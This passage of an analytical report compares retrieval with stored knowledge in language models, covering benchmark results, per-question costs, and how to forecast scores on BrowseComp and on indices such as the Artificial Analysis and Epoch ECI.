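Ratios like 25 and 50 are easy to misuse because they depend on which facts the questions ask for. If the facts are common, the large model can already answer without retrieval, so retrieval replaces little. If the facts are newer than the training data, no closed-book model of any size can have stored them, so the ratio has no upper limit. A developer can calculate the ratio for a particular job by testing a small model with retrieval, then finding the smallest closed-book model in the same family that matches its score.

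### How small a model can be and still use a document

The model still has to understand what it reads, however good the collection is. In *NanoKnow*, smaller models gain more from a supplied passage only when the gain is measured as the ratio of the score with the passage to the score without it. This comparison uses results on Natural Questions, averaged over the versions of each model, for questions whose answers were in the training text.

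| Model size | Closed-book | With an answer passage | Gain in points | Share of missed questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 22.5% | 48.4% | 25.9 | 0.33 |
| 2.2 billion | 27.7% | 52.4% | 24.7 | 0.34 |

With retrieval, the smallest model doubled its score but still got almost everything wrong. The other two recovered about the same share of what they had missed, so these results give no reason to expect retrieval to help a very small model most.

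The two larger models also used a passage better when its subject was more familiar. Given the original SQuAD passages, they scored 4 to 6 points higher on questions whose answers had appeared in their training text. Stored knowledge may help a model read, or these questions may be easier. The models trained on anonymized text, described earlier, read supplied passages well with almost no stored facts, which favours the second explanation.

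*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of model sizes on fresh news. Its software turns the previous day's articles into four-option multiple-choice questions, producing 2,000 or more for about $4. Each model was given the question alone, and then the question with its source article. The table shows some of the results for 22 March 2025.

| Model | Question only | With the article |
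|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.7% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 56.3% | 96.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1% | 59.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.0% | 96.2% |

Retrieval narrows the gap between small and large models, as Li and colleagues conclude, but only when the small model has at least about 1.5 billion parameters. Giving the models the article cuts the gap between the 1.5-billion and 72-billion Qwen models from 14.6 points to 5.9, much as search nearly closed the gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on SimpleQA. When the small model has fewer than about 1.5 billion parameters, the gap widens. Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, it grows from 22.9 points to 37.2, because the larger model can use the article and the smaller one often can't.

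The threshold can differ from 1.5 billion parameters because training matters as well as size. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored clearly above chance, although it is slightly smaller than the smallest *NanoKnow* model. Harder reading would raise the threshold. Each OKBench question asks for one fact from one news article, and the right answer is among the options. A small model that passes this test could still fail on BrowseComp questions, which often require combining six documents.

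The questions also depend less on new information than the benchmark's name suggests. People checked 200 of them and found that 92% were clear, but only 66% were both clear and impossible to answer from older knowledge. This helps explain how the largest models got more than half the questions right without the article.

A developer with a limited budget may gain more from a better retriever than from a larger model. Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the top three results from a search of one day's news. It scored 93.5% with BM25, close to the 94.8% it scored when given the right article, but 77.7% with DPR, which compares texts as lists of numbers. That 15.8-point gap is more than twice the gap between Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 72B when both have the article. The best retriever depends on the questions, since a newer one outperformed BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus. News questions tend to repeat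 names and phrases from the article, which suits BM25's word matching.

### Braintrust's test of newer models

Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) extends the comparison to recent models. Braintrust sells software for testing AI systems, and the article recommends You.com's search as the first choice for recent events, so this is a vendor's test. Braintrust published its code and took the questions from a public benchmark, LiveNewsBench. All four models answered the same 1,329 questions about events from May to December 2025.

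| Model | Without search | With You.com search | Share of missed questions recovered | Cost per question with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% | 0.79 | 4.6 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% | 0.79 | 1.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% | 0.72 | 7.5 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% | 0.69 | 4.2 cents |

Search reduced the range of scores from 47.9 points to 5.6. This agrees with OKBench, but it is weak evidence about model size, because the differences without search probably depend a lot on when each model's training data ended. GPT-5.6 Terra's closed-book accuracy fell from 64% on events from May to 34% on events from December. A large model with older data would score low on this test without search and recover with it, just as a small one would.

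The results are more useful for comparing prices. GPT-5.6 Terra costs 2.5 cents more per question than DeepSeek V4 Flash and answers 4.2% more of the questions correctly. Each additional right answer therefore costs about 61 cents, which is cheap for a bank but expensive for a free news app.

Some of the remaining errors have little to do with model size or search. Every set-up gave four as the number of seats a Dutch party had gained in an election, but the answer in the key is three. Questions that combined several facts or needed a calculation were 13.3 points harder than questions about a single fact, even with search. Braintrust suggests doing the arithmetic in code, which would be cheaper than moving to a larger model.

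### Training the facts in

The opposite approach is to keep the small model and teach it more. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) observe that repeating a document in training teaches a model surprisingly little. In Active Reading, a model first proposes ways to study a document, such as making a timeline, linking it to related facts or quizzing itself. It then uses each method to write new text, which becomes training data.

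They tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleWikiQA, the 3,449 SimpleQA questions with a Wikipedia source. All the methods that generate text produced about 4 billion words, more than a million for each test question.

| Method | SimpleWikiQA |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| Training on the documents themselves | 15.9% |
| Training on paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
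| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| No extra training, gold document supplied | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, gold document supplied | 90.6% |

The trained model matched the untrained 8B model reading the gold document, which is a strong result for closed-book answering. But the untrained model reads documents poorly because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The 70B model, which had that training, scored 24 points higher with the same documents. A developer choosing between the two approaches should compare Active Reading with the best small model that reads well, which the table doesn't include.

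Lin and colleagues also trained on exactly the documents behind the test questions, about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When they added up to 16 times as many documents, accuracy dropped sharply. They recovered it by mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text and raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights.

With those changes they trained WikiExpert, an 8-billion-parameter model, on all of Wikipedia, using 8 trillion tokens, half of them generated by Active Reading. Its score on the full SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, ahead of the 17.1% scored by a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, which tests more common facts, it scored 68.5%, far behind the Llama model's 82.7%. Better training can thus make up for a 50-fold difference in size on rare facts from Wikipedia, though not on general trivia. WikiExpert still missed three-quarters of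 the SimpleQA questions, although Wikipedia should fit easily in 8 billion parameters storing 2 bits each.

On questions about company accounts, Active Reading did well at extracting facts and less well at the rest. The best Active Reading model scored 66.2% on the extraction questions and 26.8% on the whole set. The untrained 8B model scored 84.7% and 44.4% when given the documents. Lin and colleagues accept that supplying the text still works substantially better. They argue that stored facts may let a model connect information that no single search would bring together, but they didn't test this.

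### What each question costs

For a model with search, the cost of one question is

reading + writing + (searches × fee) + (monthly cost of the collection / questions per month).

The example below uses the earlier prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for a large model, and a tenth of those prices for a small one. The question has 50 tokens and the answer 200. A search adds 2,550 tokens of reading and 50 of writing. The web search fee is one cent. The private collection is 326 gigabytes, the size of *NanoKnow*'s index. Its storage cost is an assumed 10 cents per gigabyte per month, shared among 100,000 questions.

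| Cost in cents | Large model, closed-book | Small model, web search | Small model, own collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Writing | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Search fee | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Storage | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.05 | 1.39 | 0.42 |

Whether the small model is cheaper than the large one depends on the search fee. The small model costs less than half as much as the large one when it searches its own collection, but a third more when it uses paid web search. A $200-a-month server for the private index would add 0.2 cents per question. At only 1,000 questions a month, storage and the server would add over 23 cents per question, and web search would be far cheaper.

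One search per question is optimistic, since GPT-5.6 Terra averaged about two searches and 21,900 tokens per question in Braintrust's test. At that rate, the small model with web search would cost about 4.3 cents per question, four times as much as the large model answering from memory. GPT-5.6 Terra also took longer on questions where it searched more, averaging 6.2 seconds with one search, 9.1 seconds with two and 24.4 seconds with five or more.

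Cost alone favours whichever model gives cheap wrong answers, so the comparison also needs a price for errors. Suppose the large model gets 51% of a set of news questions right from memory for 1.05 cents each, and the small one gets 80% right with search for 4.3 cents. The extra accuracy is worth paying for if a wrong answer does more harm than

(4.3 − 1.05) / (0.80 − 0.51) ≈ 11 cents.

For almost any serious use, a small model with search is worth its extra cost over a large model without it. On familiar facts, though, the large model might get 95% right from memory, so the small model with search would cost more without being more accurate.

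Training a model on the facts replaces a cost per question with a large upfront cost. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token, or about 4 × 10²³ for WikiExpert. On processors that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rent for $2 an hour, that would cost about $530,000, not including the cost of generating the training text. In the example above, a small model's answer costs about 1.3 cents more with one web search than from memory. The training would therefore pay for itself after roughly 40 million questions, if the trained model answered them as well as a model with search and the facts hadn't changed in the meantime.

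## Projecting knowledge-dependent performance when search is standard

Forecasters often extend the trend in past scores. If the earlier models were tested without search and the later ones with it, part of the rise comes from adding search, and the next generation of models can't repeat that gain. Forecasters would do better to start from the conditions in which people will use the model, group tasks by how much search helps, and fit a separate trend to each group.

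### State the conditions of use

A forecast of "performance with search" should specify the search engine, the limits on searching and reading, and the sources the model can reach, because these can change the score substantially. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4, its March 2026 model, scored 82.7% on BrowseComp, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard of published results. Parallel, a company that sells search services, tested the same model with a limit of 25 searches and page visits. The model scored 53% with one of Parallel's own search products, 42% with Tavily's and 40% with Exa's. Parallel has an interest in that ranking, but even the highest of these scores is about 30 points below the one OpenAI reported.

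Long searches also produce more text than a model can hold at once, so some set-ups delete or summarize old results so the model can continue. Doing this raised the BrowseComp score of GLM-4.7, a Chinese model with public weights, from 52.0% to 67.5%. Steel.dev notes that Claude Opus 5 reached 90.8% with a budget of 10 million tokens, which few products would allow.

Someone forecasting for a product that permits three searches should therefore test current models with three searches and project from those results. Published scores can help estimate how fast models are improving, but they are a poor guide to how well current models perform under that limit.

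### Sort the tasks

Simple lookups are questions about a single fact that is stated plainly on some page. OpenAI's models with search scored near 90% on SimpleQA in March 2025, so there is little improvement left to project for old facts. There is more room on recent news, where the best model in Braintrust's test scored 84.8% with search. Forecasters should therefore use fresh questions to project performance on simple lookups.

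Long searches require many queries and several documents. BrowseComp has the longest record of scores for this kind of task.

Expert reasoning needs background knowledge and several correct steps, and search often helps only a little. Humanity's Last Exam is the usual benchmark, but its makers chose the questions partly because they were hard to answer by searching. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, they flagged a question if a model answered it correctly with search but incorrectly without it. People then checked the flagged questions and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. Expert work outside the benchmark includes many questions like the removed ones, so search will probably help more there.

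### Use log-odds near the ceiling

A model that improves from 50% to 55% eliminates a tenth of its errors. One that improves from 90% to 95% eliminates half of them. Percentage points treat the two gains as equal, and a straight line through percentages eventually passes 100%. Log-odds avoid both problems. For a score *S*, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(S / (1 − S)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 95% has 2.94.

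Log-odds also fit a standard model of test scores. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope α as

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Rearranged, this becomes

ln(S / (1 − S)) = α(C − D).

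If capability grows at a steady pace, log-odds rise in a straight line and the percentage follows an S-shaped curve. Steady growth is a separate assumption that the formula can't justify.

Humanity's Last Exam illustrates the problem with mixing scores with and without tools in one trend. The early scores come from *Agents Go Deep*, a DeepLearning.AI article about OpenAI's Deep Research agent, and the later ones come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1.

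| Trend | Early 2025 | 2026 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 9.1% (o1) | 60.9% | 2.74 |
| With tools | 26.6% (Deep Research) | 65.0% | 1.63 |
| Mixed | 9.1% (o1, no tools) | 65.0% (with tools) | 2.92 |

The mixed trend overstates progress with tools by almost 80%. Scores without tools rose faster than scores with them, as they did for the Claude models described earlier. Part of the early gap between o1 and Deep Research reflects a better model, since Deep Research ran on an early version of o3, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025).

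Even scores with tools aren't fully comparable over time. Deep Research took an earlier version of the exam with 3,000 questions, before Scale AI removed the searchable ones, so its score is probably slightly inflated relative to later ones. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, later scores may be inflated too, because search engines have since indexed copies of the exam. Zoom also notes that people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions, which tend to be higher.

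### BrowseComp from 2025 to 2026

Deep Research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*. InfoQ (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of the result as "around half of the problems". In July 2026 OpenAI reported 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and called it a new state of the art. The later score is 40.7 percentage points higher, a rise from 0.06 to 2.47 in log-odds.

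However, Sol Ultra is a team of four agents that work in parallel, and a single GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4%. Anthropic had already reported a higher team score. Steel.dev lists Claude Mythos 5, released in June, at 88.0% alone and notes that a team of agents reached 93.3%. OpenAI's table and Steel.dev's ranking both put the single-agent 88% beside Sol Ultra's 92.2%, so a reader who didn't check the notes would miss Anthropic's higher team score and conclude that OpenAI had the better system for long searches.

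Working in a team raised the log-odds of Claude Mythos 5 by 0.64, Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.36, GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.23 and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.15. A forecast therefore needs separate trends for single agents and teams. The table below shows only single agents from OpenAI. The scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's July announcement. The scores for the three GPT models before them come from Steel.dev, which links each to an OpenAI announcement. The last score comes from OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra.

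| Date | Model | BrowseComp | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Deep Research | 51.5% | 0.06 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 54.9% | 0.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 0.65 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 1.56 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 1.69 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 2.24 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 2.38 |

Deep Research is an awkward starting point because OpenAI had trained it for this kind of task and it was far ahead of general models of its time, such as GPT-4o with browsing, which scored 1.9%. A straight line through the six GPT models rises by 0.18 a month and reaches 97% in March 2027. If the line includes Deep Research, it rises by 0.14 a month and reaches 96%. A straight line through the percentages of the six GPT models would reach 114%.

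A team's advantage over a single agent is therefore equivalent to between 1 and 3.5 months of progress at the faster rate. Someone who compared a single agent from one release with a team from the next could mistake that advantage for a sudden acceleration.

The projection depends more on the quality of the answer key than on the choice of starting point. Weights & Biases reports that people solved 29.2% of the 1,255 questions they attempted, and 86.4% of their answers matched the key. If the key were wrong in every mismatch, and equally often on the other questions, no model should score much above 86%. Several have, so many of the mismatches were probably human mistakes, but some may be errors in the key. If the highest possible score is *c*, the formula becomes

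ln(S / (c − S)).

Setting *c* to 0.95 lowers the projection for March 2027 from 97% to 94%. Epoch AI makes the same kind of correction when it knows a benchmark's error rate. Its *Included benchmarks* describes an extreme case, the first version of FrontierMath, which had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers.

Log-odds also magnify noise near the ceiling. With 1,266 questions, the margin of error on a score of 91.5% is about 1.5 points, or 0.2 in log-odds. On a score of 51.5%, it is almost 3 points but only 0.11 in log-odds. The rise of 0.13 in log-odds from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could therefore be chance. With scores this high, a forecaster would learn little from another year of BrowseComp results about which models search better, and should move to a harder test. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. BrowseComp scores took about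 one year to reach 90%, since Steel.dev lists GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.5, at 90.1% in April 2026.

### Correct the trend for memory

Some of the rise on BrowseComp may come from answers that newer models have memorized. A forecaster can correct for this by fitting the trend to *R*, the share of questions missed closed-book that the model recovers with search, instead of the full score. This requires a closed-book run of each model. OpenAI published closed-book scores with the original benchmark (0.6% for GPT-4o and 9.9% for o1), but its tables for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain none.

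A rough correction is still possible. If Deep Research had memorized as many answers as o1, its *R* is 46%. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models, whose closed-book scores ranged from about 20% to 45%. If GPT-6 Astra's score is in that range, its *R* is between 85% and 89%. The rise in log-odds from Deep Research to GPT-6 Astra then shrinks from 2.32 to between 1.86 and 2.28. Recalling complete answers would account for at most a fifth of the progress, unless GPT-6 Astra has memorized more than any of those six models.

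This correction leaves out partial knowledge that helps a model choose its first queries. Comparing BrowseComp with LiveBrowseComp, the set of questions about recent facts, tells us more about the effect of that knowledge. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 72.1% on BrowseComp and 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp, a gap of 1.22 in log-odds (0.95 versus −0.27).

That gap is half as large as the whole rise across models on BrowseComp since early 2025, but this doesn't show that half the progress came from memory. The gap is the difference between one model's scores on two benchmarks, so it doesn't measure improvement from one model to the next. Deep Research would probably also have done worse on fresh questions. If its gap had also been 1.22, progress on fresh questions would have been as large as on BrowseComp.

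The size of the gap is uncertain too. LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions, so sampling error alone could move its log-odds by 0.2. New and obscure facts may be harder to find with the one search service the models used. Most important, the researchers' 72.1% for GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp is well below OpenAI's 82.7%. Comparing OpenAI's figure with the 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp would give a log-odds gap of 1.84, a third of which comes from differences in set-up.

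With those reservations, the gap gives a starting estimate for fresh questions. The other six models have gaps of 0.94 to 1.42 in log-odds. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% on BrowseComp is 2.38 in log-odds, and subtracting those gaps gives a score of 72% to 81% with OpenAI's tools and budget. For a user whose questions concern recent or private information, that range is a better basis for planning than 91.5%.

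The last step is to combine the groups in the proportions of the actual job. Suppose 60% of a research assistant's questions are simple lookups that it gets right 90% of the time, 30% are long searches at 76%, and 10% are expert problems at 65%. Its overall accuracy is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.76 + 0.10 × 0.65 = 83%.

Six months of progress at 0.18 a month would raise the score on long searches to about 90%. If the other two groups stayed where they are, the total would be 88%. Performance on expert problems might also improve, since scores on Humanity's Last Exam with tools rose by about 0.09 a month on average from early 2025, but the latest Claude models have barely gained. If performance on expert problems rose at that average rate, the total would be one point higher.

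### What the Artificial Analysis index rewards

Many forecasts use a composite index instead of individual benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several tests, so the weights determine how much a model's knowledge affects its score.

In January 2026 Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, along with a mathematics test and a coding test. The same update added AA-Omniscience, which tests recall directly, with a weight of 12.5%, though a researcher quoted by VentureBeat saw the removals as a shift to measuring intelligence "less by recall and more by economically useful action". According to Artificial Analysis, the weight of AA-Omniscience fell to 12% in June and rose to 15% in September.

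Version 5.0 of the index, from October 2026, keeps AA-Omniscience at 15%, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. HLE-Diamond, the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, counts for another 10%, and half of its questions test knowledge. Models answer both sets without tools, so closed-book knowledge makes up about 20% of the index.

None of the nine tests in the index measures web search. One of them, a set of long office projects, cuts the model off from the internet, and another supplies the documents and forbids browsing. Version 5.0 of the index dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks that gave models a web search tool, though Artificial Analysis still runs it separately. The index has therefore become a better measure of what models can do with supplied files and code, but a worse guide to products that search the web.

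If a model's closed-book accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises by 20 points, the accuracy component adds

0.10 × 20 = 2 points

to the index. The total can change by more or less, because the hallucination rate usually changes as well. Take a model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 30 / 50, or 60%. The table shows the effect of 20 more right answers, depending on which questions they come from.

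| The 20 questions were previously | New hallucination rate | Change from hallucination rate | Total change in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 wrong, 8 declined | 60% | 0 | +2.0 |
| All wrong | 33% | +1.3 | +3.3 |
| All declined | 100% | −2.0 | 0 |

In the last case, the model knows far more but the index doesn't change. The model still gives 30 wrong answers, but these now account for every question it misses. An unchanged index therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing.

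A two-point difference is small relative to the index's range but can change the order of the leading models. OpenAI's launch page lists GPT-6 Astra at 61.2 on version 4.1.1, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7, Claude Opus 5 at 63.1 and Claude Fable 5 at 62.1. Accuracy had a weight of 8% in that version, so 20 more points of accuracy would have added 1.6 points to GPT-6 Astra's score and moved it from fourth place to third.

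Changes to the index can matter just as much. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several graders and updated one test in August, most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The January overhaul lowered the top score from 73 to about 50. For this reason, Raschka's online gallery of model designs keeps index scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separate. A forecaster should keep versions separate too, or recompute all the scores from the individual tests with one set of weights.

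Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes how it weights abilities by how often they appear in the tasks of a field such as law or finance. Those weights are easier to defend than the general ones in a forecast about one profession.

### How Epoch's index treats knowledge and tools

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's ECI, places models and benchmarks on one scale by fitting the formula above to all the scores together, so Epoch AI doesn't set weights by hand. A benchmark influences a model's result more when its difficulty is close to the model's capability. When nearly every model scores 95% on a test, the scores give little evidence of which is better, so the test's influence shrinks even if no one removes it.

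The index currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Its closed-book tests of knowledge include SimpleQA Verified, TriviaQA and MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The index also includes DeepResearchBench, a test of web research, but not BrowseComp.

The ECI has no fixed weights, so a 20-point rise in closed-book accuracy has no single effect on it. For example, a rise from 40% to 60% is an increase of 0.81 in log-odds, which corresponds to 8.1 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. If the model has ten equally informative scores, its ECI rises by about 0.8. On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

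The ECI formula has no term for tools. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, and the formula assigns the benchmark a single difficulty. This works if every model has the same tools on that benchmark, but if only some had search, those models would appear more capable. Epoch AI's scores for Humanity's Last Exam, at least, seem to come from a consistent source. LLM Reference's *HLE No Tools* matches one of Epoch AI's entries to Scale AI's leaderboard, where models have no tools. The ECI therefore rewards expert knowledge without search on one benchmark and web research on another, and a reader can't separate the two in the total score.

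Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for knowledge. Even a knowledge index wouldn't show whether knowledge is growing faster or slower than other abilities, because the method scales each domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

The ECI can still help forecast search performance if it predicts search scores. Epoch AI lists ECI values from 150.0 to 158.6 for GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A line through these four models' log-odds on BrowseComp rises by 0.19 for each ECI point. The table shows the scores that this line predicts for models from other developers.

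| Model | ECI | Predicted BrowseComp score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | 79% | 79.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 85% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 75% | 85.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 150.7 | 57% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 52% | 83.4% |

The two Claude predictions are almost exact, but the others are too low by 11 to 31 points. Uncertainty in the ECI could explain the miss for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose 90% interval runs from 152.5 to 163.0, but not the miss for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The developers of the two Chinese models may have trained them more heavily for search, or the set-ups may have been more generous, since GLM-5.1, for example, had context management. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that without context management GLM-5.1 scored 68.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 61.4%, much closer to the predictions. A general index is a reasonable basis for projecting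 search scores within one developer's models, but it is unsafe across developers unless everyone uses the same set-up.

### Should an index keep closed-book tests?

The case for removing closed-book questions is that most people use models that can search. Search nearly closed the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA, so an index that counts the closed-book gap underrates the small model as a product. Closed-book tests may also encourage developers to use parameters and training for rare facts that a search would supply. If Karpathy is right that models should store less of this knowledge, an index with 20% closed-book questions penalizes the better design.

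The first argument for closed-book tests is that search benchmarks don't expose omissions, such as the missing warning about warfarin and kale. Closed-book tests don't measure omissions directly either, but a model that can't answer a question about the interaction is unlikely to mention it unprompted.

Unlike a search test, a closed-book test doesn't depend on the search engine or the current state of the web, so a tester can repeat it next year under the same conditions. Closed-book tests are also cheap to run, and they show how a model behaves when it doesn't know something, which matters just as much when a search finds nothing.

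On balance, closed-book tests should be included, but as a separate score beside the total. In the total, a gain in memory can offset a loss in coding, and few readers will notice. The larger fault of the Artificial Analysis index for this purpose is that it has no web search test to compare with the closed-book ones. If it gave BrowseComp's successor the same weight as AA-Omniscience, users who search and users who don't could each see the result that applies to them.

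How much closed-book accuracy should count depends on how often the model will answer without useful search results. If a share *b* of the questions has to be answered from memory, expected accuracy is

(1 − b) × S + b × C,

where *S* is the accuracy with search on the other questions and *C* is the closed-book accuracy on these. A 20-point rise in *C* adds 2 points when *b* is 10%. The 10% weight for accuracy in the Artificial Analysis index is thus about right for a product that answers one question in ten from memory, too high for one that always searches, and far too low for one that never does.

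### Where closed-book scores still forecast well

Closed-book scores are the right basis for a forecast when *b* is close to 1. The clearest case is a model that runs offline, on a phone without a signal or on a secure network. Even then, the choice of score depends on whether the device can hold a collection of documents. A nurse's tablet with a stored drug reference is an open-book system, so the gold-document score is a better starting point.

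A model may also have to answer from memory when sources are blocked or paywalled. A search agent that looks for a court ruling or a journal article may get only an abstract or a login page. Suppose a model gets 90% right when it can read the source and 40% right from memory. If 30% of a law firm's questions depend on sources the model can't open, its expected accuracy is 75%, and buying access could raise that by up to 15 points. The 40% should be measured on questions about those same sources, because the developer may not have been able to read them either and may have left them out of the training data. A general closed-book score would then overestimate how well the model answers these questions from memory.

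Tight time limits have a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Terra took an average of 6.2 seconds with a single search, which is too long for a voice assistant that must reply within two seconds. Such a product can search only when the user agrees to wait, so its ordinary answers will be about as accurate as the model's closed-book score with little or no reasoning, since reasoning also takes time. Published closed-book scores, however, often come from the highest reasoning setting.

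Risk assessments use closed-book tests to measure the dangerous knowledge in a model's weights. The score predicts well how much help a person could get from the model without web access. Assessors can also use it to check whether filtering hazardous text out of the training data worked. If the model can search, the score is only a lower limit on that help, because even a filtered model can use hazardous information when a document supplies it. An assessor who expects misuse with web access has to run the test with search on and with as large a budget as a determined attacker could have.
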